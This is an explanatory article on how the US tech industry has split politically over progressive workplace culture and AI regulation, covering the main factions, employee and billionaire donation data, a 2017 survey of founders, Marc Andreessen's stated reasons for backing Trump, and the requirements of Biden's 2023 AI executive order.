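# Political polarisation in the US tech industry over AI regulation and "woke" culture

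## Who are the camps in the tech industry's argument over AI?

The US technology industry has leaned Democratic since the 1990s, and Silicon Valley still votes that way. But from about 2020, some of the industry's best-known founders and investors moved to the political right. They blamed progressive culture in their own companies, Democratic policy and, from 2023, attempts to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) in the name of safety. Over the same period, a second argument developed within the industry about AI itself, between people who want it built as fast as possible and people who fear it could end in catastrophe. Many of the same people take part in both arguments, but those who agree about company culture often disagree about AI, and vice versa.

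"Silicon Valley", the usual shorthand for the industry, covers three groups with different politics: founders and chief executives, who run the companies; venture investors, who buy stakes in young companies and make their money from the few that grow large; and employees, who far outnumber both. In early 2017 they could look like one bloc. When Google workers walked out over Donald Trump's immigration restrictions, a co-founder and the chief executive joined them. *Even as tech bosses swing to the right* (Riccardi, 2025) reported that thousands marched against Trump in San Jose in April 2025, with no tech executives to be seen. Santa Clara County, which covers most of the Valley, had voted 68% to 28% for Kamala Harris the previous November.

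Donation records are a better guide to engineers' views than county votes. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, found a split inside OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a campaign against Alex Bores, a New York congressional candidate who supported AI safety laws, while 16 of its employees gave money to Bores. At its rival Anthropic, the chief executive and the staff donors were on the same side. These donors are few and unusually rich, so their donations show disagreement within OpenAI but not much about the whole workforce. Investors are divided too. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, endorsed Trump in 2024, but one of their own general partners, John O'Farrell, backed Harris, according to Fortune (2024). So did more than 200 investors, founders and tech leaders, according to Axios' *More than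 200 venture capitalists pledge support to Kamala Harris* (2024).

The industry's alliance with the Democrats is fairly recent. In the chip era, from the 1960s into the 1980s, the Valley's executives tended to vote Republican like other business leaders, the historian Margaret O'Mara recounts in *How Silicon Valley went from conservative, to anti-establishment, to liberal*. David Packard, co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, served as Richard Nixon's deputy secretary of defense. The personal-computer generation that followed claimed to have no politics. Steve Jobs said in 1984 that he had never voted, although two years earlier he had spent two weeks lobbying Congress for a tax break on school computers (O'Mara, *Silicon Politics*, 2020). Bill Clinton courted the Valley before announcing his run for president, and in 1992 he chose Al Gore, one of the few members of Congress with a serious interest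 in technology, as his running mate. *White Collar Tech, Blue Silicon Valley*, a business-history paper, dates the region's role as a Democratic bulwark to that year. The industry still kept friends in both parties, and the Clinton White House and the Republican Congress together let internet companies regulate themselves.

### Two disagreements and their vocabulary

One disagreement is over progressive culture. "Woke" is now mostly a critic's label for progressive attention to race, gender and other group inequalities. DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) refers to company programmes on hiring, training and the representation of different groups. Critics often use both terms disapprovingly. *The tech right-MAGA alliance is far from over*, an essay in The Spectator by a sympathiser of the tech right, offers "Technology people who aren't crazy leftists" as one definition of the group, and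 says many of them shifted politically because of "the excesses of wokeness and DEI". Supporters of the same programmes would describe them as fair hiring.

The other disagreement is about how fast AI should advance and who should control it. Three legal terms recur in it. Preemption means that a federal law or order overrides state laws, in this case those on AI. Regulatory capture means that established companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. A compute threshold is the number of calculations used in training above which a law applies to a model. A threshold of 10^26 calculations (a one followed by 26 zeros), for example, would cover frontier models, the most capable of their time, but exempt the smaller models that most startups build.

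The camps disagree about what "safety" means. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) likened the term to "election integrity", which everyone supports but people define differently. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, sorts AI politics into six groups. According to its September edition, one group uses "safety" to mean extinction risk, another bias and discrimination, and a third the protection of children. People on the tech right see talk of safety as a disguise for regulatory capture.

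### What each camp wants from government

Writers divide the camps differently. Gage identifies six, while Schneier, in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, identifies three. Nicastro (2026), in *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, found three among conservatives alone. Many people fit more than one camp.

The tech right consists of founders, investors and their allies in technology who back Republican politics. RealClearBooks' *The First Tech Right* (2025) credits the name to *Understanding the Tech Right*, a 2023 post by the right-wing writer Richard Hanania. Hanania described a group that accepts inequality, welcomes change and regards "wokeness" as its main enemy, but differs from most conservatives in favouring legal immigration. The tech right wants light regulation, a single federal AI policy instead of fifty state ones, and public money for advanced research.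 Its members include Andreessen, Elon Musk and David Sacks, the investor who became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Their commitment to Trump varies. The Argument distinguishes those who mainly wanted deregulation, such as Andreessen and Horowitz, from earnest populists around the investor Peter Thiel.

Accelerationists hold that companies should develop AI as fast as they can, with few restrictions. Their online movement, effective accelerationism or e/acc, appeared on Twitter in late 2022 around a then-anonymous account called Based Beff Jezos. Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, spread milder versions. Accelerationists mostly want government to leave AI alone, above all open-source models, which anyone may download and modify. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), which is hostile to the movement, says its worst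 fault is "blind faith in markets" to steer technology. Fewer people use the e/acc label now than at its peak in 2024, and the tech right has absorbed much of the movement's spirit, according to Justen in *A guide to the AI tribes*.

The AI safety camp consists of researchers, funders and campaigners who want to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. Most want binding rules on the companies that build frontier models, and some want a halt to development. Its organisations include the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known pessimist, wrote in 1998 that reaching superhuman intelligence as fast as possible was the "Interim Meaning of Life", but now wants to shut AI development down. The camp is divided over Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 over safety concerns. People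 around Yudkowsky see it as another company building dangerous AI, while others see it as a cautious competitor that might set a standard for the rest.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available. It started among Oxford philosophers and first concentrated on extreme poverty, which remains a core concern, but by 2019 its leading thinkers ranked rogue AI as the most pressing threat to humanity's survival. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours both reflect that shift. EA's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It has put more than $530 million into reducing AI risk, according to Justen, whose employer it funds. EA as a whole has no programme for AI law, but the part of it that works on AI wants much the same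 things as the safety camp, so opponents use the two names interchangeably. They are wrong to do so, because the safety camp now includes many scientists and campaigners from outside EA.

The AI ethics camp focuses on harms that AI systems already cause: biased facial recognition, discriminatory sentencing tools, surveillance, the treatment of data workers, and the concentration of power in a few companies. It wants government to stop harmful uses and hold the companies accountable. The Biden White House drew on its ideas for the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Timnit Gebru, who left Google in a public dispute in 2020, and Joy Buolamwini are leading figures, and the AI Now Institute is the best-known organisation. Gage now treats the left's "AI populists" as a separate faction, who care more about who controls the technology than about what it is.

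The populist right distrusts large technology companies and often wants AI restricted. Nicastro lists its worries as lost jobs, power in the hands of an unaccountable few, and damage to families, children and local communities. It wants limits on minors' access to chatbots and on building data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on. Writing in a conservative magazine, Nicastro admits that its proposals on jobs are vaguer because they raise uncomfortable questions for Republicans. Senator Josh Hawley and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon are prominent in this camp. Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah share its concerns, though neither is an obvious populist.

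### Where the camps stand on both disagreements

| Camp | Progressive culture | Speed and control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tech right | Against | Fast, under light federal rules |
| Accelerationists | Indifferent in theory; leading voices against | As fast as possible, with few restrictions |
| AI safety camp | No common position | Binding limits on frontier models; some want a halt |
| Effective altruism | No common position | As the safety camp, among those who work on AI |
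| AI ethics camp | For | Strict rules on present harms; doubts about extinction |
| Populist right | Against | Restrictions to protect children, jobs and communities |

The tech right and the populist right are allies in the middle column, but they are opponents on AI, and in 2025 they fought publicly over it. Sacks and his allies tried to get Congress to pass a moratorium that would have penalised states for regulating AI. Hawley, Bannon, Senator Rand Paul and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene opposed it, as did Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, two of the most left-wing members of the Senate. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Senators can oppose preemption for reasons unrelated to AI, such as states' rights, so the margin is weak evidence of how many wanted AI slowed. The vote does show that the dispute isn't simply between Republicans who support AI and Democrats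 who oppose it. The Trump administration has had to appeal to both wings of the right. UnHerd (2025) noted that Vice President JD Vance, in a speech in Paris, promised an AI policy that would be highly deregulatory and would also "center American workers".

Musk is harder to place. In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) pointed out that the heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not sign. A year later Musk was backing Trump. Hanania, who freely mocks progressives, saw nothing inherently right-wing about fearing human extinction and reported that some on the tech right thought the pessimists had a good case.

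The safety and ethics camps both want regulation and support many of the same policies, but they disagree about AI's risks. Ethics researchers criticised the pause letter for focusing on speculative dangers while companies were already doing harm. When the Center for AI Safety followed with a statement comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson called it "openly regulatory interference" (*Measuring the Machine*, 2026). In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) trace much of the dispute to a factual disagreement over how likely people are to build AI agents they cannot control. The safety camp thinks this will eventually be possible, while the ethics camp puts the chance near zero for the foreseeable future.

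Many participants treat these separate disagreements as one, in part because some of the loudest voices have deliberately joined them. Andreessen's 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" listed "social responsibility" and "tech ethics" as enemies alongside the "Precautionary Principle", as Prospect reported, grouping diversity officers with researchers worried about extinction. Accelerationists can also claim to stand outside the culture war. The historian Fred Turner, quoted in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), sums up their promise as "we can get rid of 'left' and 'right'" by getting technology right. Loyalty also helps hold the alliance between the tech right and conservatives together. Hanania noticed tech-right friends exaggerating their differences with the left and excusing those with conservatives. He predicted that the alliance would not split soon, partly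 because liberals held more power and so united their opponents. Liberals lost that advantage when Republicans took the White House and Congress in January 2025, and the fight over preemption began within months.

The parties' attitudes to the tech industry are also changing. Democrats presented themselves for decades as the party of the digital future, while Republicans complained of censorship and centralised power. The journalist Michael Scherer, quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats’ Sudden Revulsion Toward Big Tech* (2026), dates the reversal to Trump's second inauguration, where technology billionaires stood behind him.

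### Timeline, 2017 to November 2026

- January 2017: Google employees and executives protest together against Trump's immigration restrictions.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT; e/acc takes shape at about the same time.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes its pause letter, which gathers over 30,000 signatures.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within days; *The ideologies fighting for the soul (and future) of AI* describes the popular "EA against e/acc" explanation as one of many rumours.
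- July 2024: Andreessen and Horowitz endorse Trump as the right choice for "Little Tech", their name for startups, as Fortune (2024) reports.
- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models.
- July 2025: The Senate rejects the moratorium on state AI laws.
- August 2025: Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz back a new $100 million fund, Leading the Future, to support AI-friendly candidates of both parties, Fortune (2025) reports.
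- December 2025: Trump signs an executive order creating a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- June 2026: Bores loses a New York primary that Fortune (2026) describes as the first race in which both sides of the AI industry fought each other.
- November 2026: Democrats flip more than 40 House seats in the midterms, and Leading the Future loses the three competitive races it had picked.

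## How many people in tech moved to the right?

Few people in tech moved to the right, judging by employee donations and local votes. In 2024, employees of the largest technology companies gave almost all their presidential donations to Harris, and Silicon Valley swung towards Trump no more than the rest of California. The total amount donated gives a quite different picture, because some of the industry's richest people moved to the right and gave far more than everyone else. Ordinary founders are the hardest group to place, because the best survey of them dates from February 2017, about three years before the shift began.

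### What founders thought in 2017

For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018), Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra surveyed technology founders and chief executives a month after Trump first took office. They approached 4,245 people chosen at random from Crunchbase, a database of people in the technology industry. Of these, 691 (16%) responded, and the researchers dropped 88 who were neither US citizens nor residents. Most of the rest were millionaires, and the median respondent's company had raised well over $1 million in venture capital. For comparison, the researchers surveyed 1,152 political donors, including many of the very largest, and 1,636 members of the public. They had registered their main predictions in advance, which made it harder to fit a theory to the results afterwards.

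In the 2016 election, 75.2% of the founders supported Hillary Clinton and 8.8% supported Trump. They were similarly liberal on most issues. About 96% supported same-sex marriage, 82% wanted universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes, and 76% favoured higher taxes on people earning over $250,000 a year. They scored very low on racial resentment, a standard measure of attitudes to Black Americans. But the survey's questions on social issues covered marriage, abortion, guns and the death penalty, not diversity programmes at work, so it provides no baseline for founders' views in the later argument over "woke" companies.

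Regulation was the exception. Among the founders, 82% thought it was too hard to fire workers and wanted the government to make it easier, while most Democratic donors and voters wanted it to be harder. About 74% of founders wanted labour unions to have less influence, compared with 18% of Democratic donors. Asked to choose among four combinations of policy, 60.1% of founders chose light regulation of business and taxes on the wealthy to fund social programmes, compared with no more than 37% of any other adult group. Most Democratic donors wanted tight regulation as well as the taxes, and most Republican donors wanted neither. Most founders weren't libertarians, though. Only 23.5% said they would like a society where government provided only defence and police, a smaller share than among ordinary Democrats.

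Broockman and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether founders dislike regulation because it costs them money. In the first, they asked a random half of each group whether it was fair for Uber, the ride-hailing company, to raise its fares when demand was high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise their prices on a holiday. If founders were merely defending their own industry, they should have judged the florists more harshly, but 93% thought Uber's practice fair and 96% thought the florists' fair. Among Democrats in the general public, only 43% thought Uber's pricing fair, and 61% thought the florists' unfair.

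The second experiment asked respondents how strongly they agreed that "Government regulation of business does more harm than good", with "business" replaced for some by the technology, financial or pharmaceutical industry. On a four-point scale, founders agreed more strongly by 0.28 points when the statement named technology, and less strongly by 0.50 points when it named finance. Democratic donors, most of whom had no stake in the technology industry, agreed more strongly by 0.46 points when the statement named technology. Founders therefore favoured their own industry no more than other Democrats did, which suggests that self-interest does not explain their answers.

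The researchers also surveyed students at Stanford, the university that produces the most founders. Among computer science majors, 57% chose the combination of light regulation and redistribution, compared with 39% of biology majors. People drawn to the industry seem to hold these views before they have companies to protect, although the careers students expect to have may already influence their views.

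The tests are good evidence against the narrowest version of the self-interest theory, in which founders object only to rules on technology. They are weaker evidence against a broader version, because anyone who runs a company, whether it sells flowers or software, gains from being free to set prices and fire people. The student survey gives some support to this broader version, because computer science majors looked like other Democrats on unions, which matter more to employers than to undergraduates. The researchers accept that economic interest also matters and that they could not establish what causes what.

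Their result shows how a founder could fall out with the Democrats after 2020 without changing any opinions. Most founders already disagreed with the party about regulation, but they voted for it anyway while other issues mattered more to them or while the party left their companies alone.

Nobody appears to have repeated the survey since. The sample came from people listed in 2013, so it missed the founders of most of today's AI companies and under-represented companies that had shut down. The closest later poll is a 2024 one by VCs for Kamala, a group of venture investors, in which 96% of respondents felt aligned with Harris's views. All of them had signed a pledge to support her, so the result can't be generalised to other investors. Trump's share among founders could have tripled from 8.8% by 2024 and still been a small minority, but no one has measured it.

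### What employees gave

Employees have left a better record, because US campaigns must report the employer of anyone who gives them more than $200. In 2016, workers at 20 technology companies gave about $4.4 million to Clinton and $146,000 to Trump, according to BuzzFeed News' *Clinton Receives Thirty Times As Much Tech Cash As Trump*. The Information, a technology news site, later found that Republicans received 8% of donations from employees of Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta in 2018, 5% in 2020 and 15% in the 2022 cycle.

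That rise is the clearest sign that some employees moved. The Republican share nearly doubled between the 2018 and 2022 midterms, which are the fairest elections to compare. Later changes are harder to judge because the best company figures for 2024 cover only the presidential race. *Tech heavyweights and rank-and-file divided on Trump vs Harris*, a Fox Business article, gives figures from OpenSecrets, a group that tracks political money. Before the election, employees of Google's parent, Alphabet, had given Harris $2.16 million, almost 40 times what they gave Trump. Employees gave Harris $835,000 and Trump $25,000 at Meta, $861,000 and $44,000 at Apple, $1.1 million and $88,000 at Microsoft, and $1 million and $116,000 at Amazon. These figures include gifts from company owners and family members, so they don't measure engineers' donations alone.

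A broader count gives Democrats a smaller lead. Political Wire's *Democrats Try to Halt Silicon Valley's Swing to the Right* (2025) quotes a Wall Street Journal estimate that about 80% of the communications and electronics sector's donations in the 2024 cycle went to Democrats, with a similar ratio at Google and Microsoft. This estimate probably isn't comparable with The Information's, since the sector is much wider than four companies, so it may not show that the drift of 2022 continued. At most, the Republican share among employees seems to have grown from about 5% to about 20%.

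Even with an owner as outspoken as Musk, workers at X, Tesla and SpaceX gave overwhelmingly to Democrats in 2024, according to *Elon Musk's employees don't share his politics* (Jones, 2024). Musk was meanwhile spending more than $75 million on Trump and other Republicans. Most of the workers' donations were small. In 2020, SpaceX employees had given Democrats seven times as much as Republicans, and Tesla employees nine times as much.

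The figures available for 2026 are narrower still. The AI news site Transformer tracks donations in races where AI policy is at stake. Google employees gave $274,451 to candidates in those races, 93% of it to Democrats. That share partly reflects which races the site follows. The largest sums went to Bores and Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 1047, and both ran as Democrats in heavily Democratic districts.

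| Election | Whose donations | Republican share | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Employees of 20 tech companies | 3% | Clinton and Trump | BuzzFeed News |
| 2018 | Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta employees | 8% | Candidates and committees | The Information |
| 2020 | The same four companies | 5% | Candidates and committees | The Information |
| 2022 | The same four companies | 15% | Candidates and committees | The Information |
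| 2024 | The same four companies and Microsoft | About 5% | Harris and Trump | Fox Business |
| 2026 | Google employees | 7% | Candidates in AI-related races | Transformer |

Employees of the AI companies gave far more per person in 2026, but much of their giving reflects views on AI rather than party loyalty. Transformer counted $5.29 million in donations from Anthropic's employees to organisations and candidates involved in AI politics. Six contributions to Public First, a bipartisan committee that backs supporters of AI safety rules, made up $3.15 million of that. Mission Local found at least $320,000 in federal donations from Google DeepMind employees, including $250,000 from one engineer. A company's total can therefore depend on one or two people. The records also omit small donors and can misstate where people work, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret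 weapon in the midterms*.

### Voters and former Democratic donors

Most people never donate to a campaign, so votes and party registration are a useful check on the donation figures. Harris won Santa Clara County by 40 points, but the county had moved 8 points towards Trump since 2020. Riccardi notes that this matched the shift across California, so it needs no explanation specific to the tech industry. The director of the county's Republican Party said the party had gained some members, but few from the industry. County results don't distinguish engineers from teachers and nurses, though, and there are too few founders to affect the totals noticeably.

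*VRscores*, a data set that links voter registrations to online worker profiles, covers 24.5 million workers between 2012 and 2024. Deseret News (2025) reported that, in political scientist Ryan Burge's analysis of the data, technology development, media and higher education had the smallest shares of Republican employees of any sectors. Registrations are better evidence about the workforce than donations because they include people who never donate. But they are a poor measure of recent changes of mind, since people can stay registered with a party for years after they stop voting for it.

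The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, more support for Trump is trickling in*, published in June 2024, was the most direct attempt to count converts. It found that about 3% of people in the main Silicon Valley cities who had given to the Democratic nominee in 2016 or 2020 gave to Trump in the following cycle. Many residents of those cities don't work in technology, so it is hard to attribute even that small figure to the industry. The count also excludes San Francisco, where Sacks held a $12 million fundraiser for Trump the week the article appeared, and it predates the endorsements of July 2024. It also misses anyone who stopped giving to Democrats without giving to Trump, or who voted for Trump without donating.

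### Why dollars and headcounts disagree

Suppose 1,000 employees of a company each give $500 to Democrats, and its founder gives $5 million to Republicans. Democrats then have 99.9% of the donors, but Republicans have about 91% of the $5.5 million donated. A reporter could truthfully write that almost all the company's donors support Democrats, or that most of the money went to Republicans. If the founder had given the same sum to Democrats four years earlier, one person's change of sides would have moved most of the company's donations from one party to the other.

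The real figures are more lopsided than the example. Musk spent $294 million on Trump and other Republicans in 2024, roughly fifty times the combined donations to Harris that Fox Business reported from employees of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

The Washington Post's *How billionaires took over American politics* (2025) found that the 100 richest Americans gave over $1 billion in the 2024 federal elections, about one dollar in every thirteen spent, and that more than 80% of it went to Republicans. Many of the 100 made their money in property, oil or retail, so this isn't a measure of the technology industry. A closer measure is the giving of billionaires from technology and finance, who gave Democrats about $186 million more than Republicans in 2020, but gave Republicans about $509 million more than Democrats in 2024.

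It is unclear from the article whether the $509 million includes Musk's $294 million. Even if it does, the other technology and finance billionaires favoured Republicans by about $215 million, so the swing extends well beyond Musk. The Washington Post did not separate the two industries, however, so much of the swing may have come from finance.

Venture investors' donations shifted to Republicans late. Pirate Wires' *Is Silicon Valley Shifting Right* (June 2024) found that the Valley's most influential venture capitalists had given $11.9 million to Democrats that year and $2.8 million to Republicans. Their donations to Republicans had fallen steeply since 2021 and 2022. Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump in July 2024.

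*Where Silicon Valley is spending its millions in political donations, charted* (Brice and Rapp, 2024) covers four years of donations instead of one. Two Democrats, Moskovitz and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, still gave the most, with more than $55 million each since 2020. Thiel, Andreessen and Horowitz came next. The totals exclude gifts made through companies and through nonprofits that don't disclose their donors, and these gifts can be large.

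### Are leaders and employees further apart in tech than elsewhere?

The political gap between bosses and staff also exists outside technology. *The Political Transformation of Corporate America, 2001–2022* (Steel, 2025) uses political donations to place 97,469 directors and executives from 9,005 large US companies on a scale from left to right. The scale depends on the recipient as well as the party, so a gift to a left-wing Democrat counts differently from one to a conservative Democrat. Throughout the period, chief executives were the most conservative group and senior managers the most liberal. Individuals' politics hardly changed as they moved between jobs, which suggests that conservatives are more likely to reach the top, rather than that promotion makes people more conservative.

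Over those two decades, corporate leaders moved left overall, from modestly conservative to roughly the centre, and those in technology moved left considerably. About 86% of the overall shift came from new leaders replacing previous ones, not from individuals changing their minds. On this evidence, conversions like Andreessen's are unusual among business leaders and too few to alter the average. Steel has since extended the analysis to 2024 and found that the leftward drift had levelled off but not reversed.

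The same study shows that by 2022, liberals outnumbered conservatives 45% to 35% among the big-business executives and directors who donated. The average dollar they gave still leaned right, and leaned further right after about 2012 than at the start of the century. The study covers only the 4,000 US companies with the highest revenue each year. This is a major limitation as evidence about the tech right, because it leaves out most startups and venture firms, where many of the best-known converts work.

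### Hidden opinions and gifts made for access

Figures like these may undercount Trump supporters, because donations are public and a frightened supporter could well avoid making one. Sacks said on his podcast in June 2024, in remarks quoted by the Los Angeles Times, that there was "a lot of preference falsification" in Silicon Valley, meaning that people hide what they really think. Supporting Trump did carry risks, and one entrepreneur told the newspaper that it had made him a pariah.

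Ballots are secret, however, so workers who hid their support for Trump in public could still vote for him. If many Silicon Valley workers had done this, the county should have swung towards him by more than places where people had less reason to hide their support. It swung by the same amount as the state. This is evidence against a large hidden vote among employees, who are numerous enough to affect the county total, but it can't rule one out among founders.

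Since Trump returned to office, liberal tech workers have also faced pressure to keep quiet about their politics. At the San Jose march in April 2025, the tech worker directing the crowd would not give Riccardi his full name because he feared that Trump's supporters would identify him. The Benton Institute's *Silicon Valley workers learn to worry about their politics* describes an industry whose employees were once known for being outspoken but are quickly becoming less so. Silence from liberal staff is therefore weak evidence that they have changed their minds.

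Gifts to a president may not reveal the donor's politics, because people who depend on the government may give to whoever runs it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration fund. A few months earlier, Trump had threatened to imprison him over money he had directed to local election offices in 2020. Brice and Rapp found that Zuckerberg gave nothing directly to candidates in the previous four years, but gave through Meta's roughly nonpartisan committee. His politics may have changed, but a chief executive with no political views might have made the same donation.

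Public Citizen, an advocacy group that campaigns against corporate power, interprets most such spending as a bid for influence. In *Big Tech Embraces Trump*, it estimates that large technology companies have spent at least $653 million to win favour with Trump and Republicans. The group inferred this motive, but if it is even partly right, a good share of the industry's Republican money since 2024 does not show what the donors believe.

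### Did the shift grow after 2024?

The richest donors have kept giving to Republicans. *Money usually wins elections* (Lake, 2026) reports a count by Americans for Tax Fairness, a progressive advocacy group, of billionaires' donations for the 2026 midterms by the start of March. The 50 families that spent most had given $344 million to Republican candidates and conservative organisations, about 79% of all the billionaire money in the count. For 2024 the group put the Republican share at 70%, but that figure covered the top 100 families, so the two figures don't establish a rise. Neither figure is limited to technology. Jeff Yass, the second-largest donor in the 2026 count, made his fortune on Wall Street.

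Musk said in 2025 that he would cut back on political giving after his time running the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting project. But by the end of June 2026 he had given at least $90 million for the midterms, Lake reports, including multimillion-dollar gifts to Republican candidates for governor in Ohio and Texas. His break with politics was brief, even if it was a sign that the shift to the right was reversing.

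Some new tech money also appears to be going to Republicans. Mission Local found that Brockman and his wife had put $50 million into two networks of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts. MAGA Inc. supports Trump, but Leading the Future is bipartisan, so only part of the money is evidence of a move to the right.

No OpenAI employee donated on the scale of the company's president, and 17 gave a total of $93,000 to Wiener, whose AI bill the company's leaders had opposed.

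## Why did some founders and investors back Trump in 2024?

Marc Andreessen, one of the investors who moved to Trump, has explained his decision in unusual detail and given two rather different sets of reasons. When he endorsed Trump in July 2024, he talked about taxes, cryptocurrency and AI. After the election, he gave a longer account of activist employees, censorship and a Democratic Party that had stopped admiring people like him. The policy complaints fit the timing of his endorsement better. Neither set of reasons explains why most of the industry, including many people just as rich, stayed with the Democrats.

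### The "Deal"

Andreessen co-created Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, then moved to California in the 1990s and co-founded Netscape, whose browser became the most popular. In a January 2025 interview with the Hoover Institution, a right-leaning research centre at Stanford, he described what he calls the Deal, an unspoken understanding that he said everyone in the industry then took for granted. Under the Deal, a founder builds a product, creates jobs, takes the company public and gets rich. Later the founder gives the money away, and the obituary reads "entrepreneur and philanthropist". The press and politicians approve at every stage.

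In Andreessen's account, the government helped founders as well as leaving them alone. Bill Clinton and Al Gore were enthusiastic about the industry, and American officials took a company's side if a foreign country seized its goods or invented a tax. Andreessen also credits Gore with the legislation that funded the network and the supercomputing centre where Andreessen did his early work.

Andreessen says the arrangement held until Barack Obama's re-election in 2012 and began to break down in 2013. He saw the change early because he sat on Facebook's board and had invested in Twitter and LinkedIn. By his account, young employees became activists, and older colleagues who wanted to seem up to date joined them. In *How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump’s Arms*, an interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, he described the young employees as "some version of radical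 Marxist". He thinks the Iraq War, the financial crisis and the Occupy Wall Street protests had radicalised them at college. Social media companies then tried to define hate speech and misinformation, which in his view led to political censorship well before Trump ran for office. One blogger replied that the same years had felt like an overdue moral awakening, and that Bernie Sanders, whom Andreessen had named, mostly wants universal healthcare and enforced antitrust law.

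Andreessen backed Hillary Clinton in 2016, reasoning that "traditional awful is better than radical awful". He said in The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* that he was confused from 2015 to 2020 and needed six years to rebuild his view of politics. One influence was James Burnham, a former Trotskyist who argued in the 1940s that a small organised elite runs every society. By 2024 Andreessen believed the Biden administration felt "seething contempt" for his industry, and he gave at least $4.5 million to super PACs supporting Trump.

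These interviews all date from after Trump's victory, and Andreessen admits that he did not understand in 2013 what he was seeing. His support for the Republican Mitt Romney in 2012 also fits poorly with his account, since he says the Deal was still working then. He calls this support a "brief detour", and The Free Press omits Romney from its list of candidates he backed, but it suggests he had disagreements with the Democrats that were unrelated to activist employees.

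### The policy case of July 2024

In *The Little Tech Agenda*, published on July 5, 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz argued that bad government policy had become the greatest threat to startups because large companies had captured regulators. They accused agencies of using investigations and threats to cripple blockchain companies, and of preparing to do the same to AI. They also complained that regulators pressed banks to drop disfavoured founders and stopped large companies from buying startups, even though such sales are one of the main ways venture investors get their money back.

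Horowitz and Andreessen promised to support or oppose politicians "regardless of party". They did not mention diversity programmes or activist employees, and they asked for more high-skilled immigration, a cause rarely associated with Trump. Eleven days later, in their podcast episode *Trump Vs. Biden* (2024), they compared the candidates' technology policies and chose Trump. Fortune reported that they based their case on taxes, AI and crypto.

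The U.S. Treasury (2024) had proposed the tax in March, as a 25% minimum on the richest 0.01% of taxpayers. Normally people owe tax on an investment's gains only when they sell it. The proposed tax would also have counted unrealised gains, which are increases in the value of things people still own. According to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, which studies the federal budget, it would have applied only to people worth more than $100 million. They would have owed 25% of their taxable income and unrealised gains combined, minus their ordinary income tax.

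A founder worth $150 million might have $2 million of taxable income and shares that have gained $98 million. A quarter of the combined $100 million is $25 million. If the founder's ordinary tax is $700,000, the extra bill is $24.3 million, before any allowance for paying over several years. The founder would owe this without having sold any shares, though the payment would count towards the tax due on a later sale.

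Andreessen and Horowitz wrote that the proposed minimum tax "would absolutely kill both startups and the venture capital industry that funds them". That is hard to believe of the typical founder, who has far less than $100 million. But the tax would have hit the most successful founders and investors, whose money funds many new startups. The law firm Alston & Bird noted in *Green Book Previews Biden's 2025 Tax Reform Debate* (2024) that the tax repeated an earlier proposal, and expected no action while Republicans controlled the House. Investors had reason to worry mainly if Democrats won both Congress and the presidency in November.

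The crypto complaint was about things the government was already doing. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, a hostile opinion piece from 2026, quotes the endorsement podcast, in which Horowitz called their firm the world's largest blockchain investor and accused Gary Gensler, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, of campaigning against crypto. He said the firm had asked Gensler for a meeting at least six times without success. Techdirt also mocks the idea that Andreessen champions small companies, since he has sat on Meta's board for years.

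### What Biden's AI order required

Trump's platform promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023. The order's text (Federal Register, 2023) is milder than that word suggests, and mainly required companies to report information. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 calculations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected it from theft, and who held the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

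Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 calculations a second had to report the clusters' location and capacity. A cluster running at that speed would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 calculations. All these numbers applied only until the Commerce Department set its own. The order also required the department to propose rules under which cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models.

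None of these provisions required a company to get permission before training or releasing a model. The order called only for a public consultation and a report on models with openly available weights, and it acknowledged "substantial benefits to innovation". It also told agencies to promote competition and create openings for small businesses. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, classes the order as applying mainly to government. Critics had a better case on the legal basis. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, pointed out that Biden drew his authority for the reporting rules from the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on national defence.

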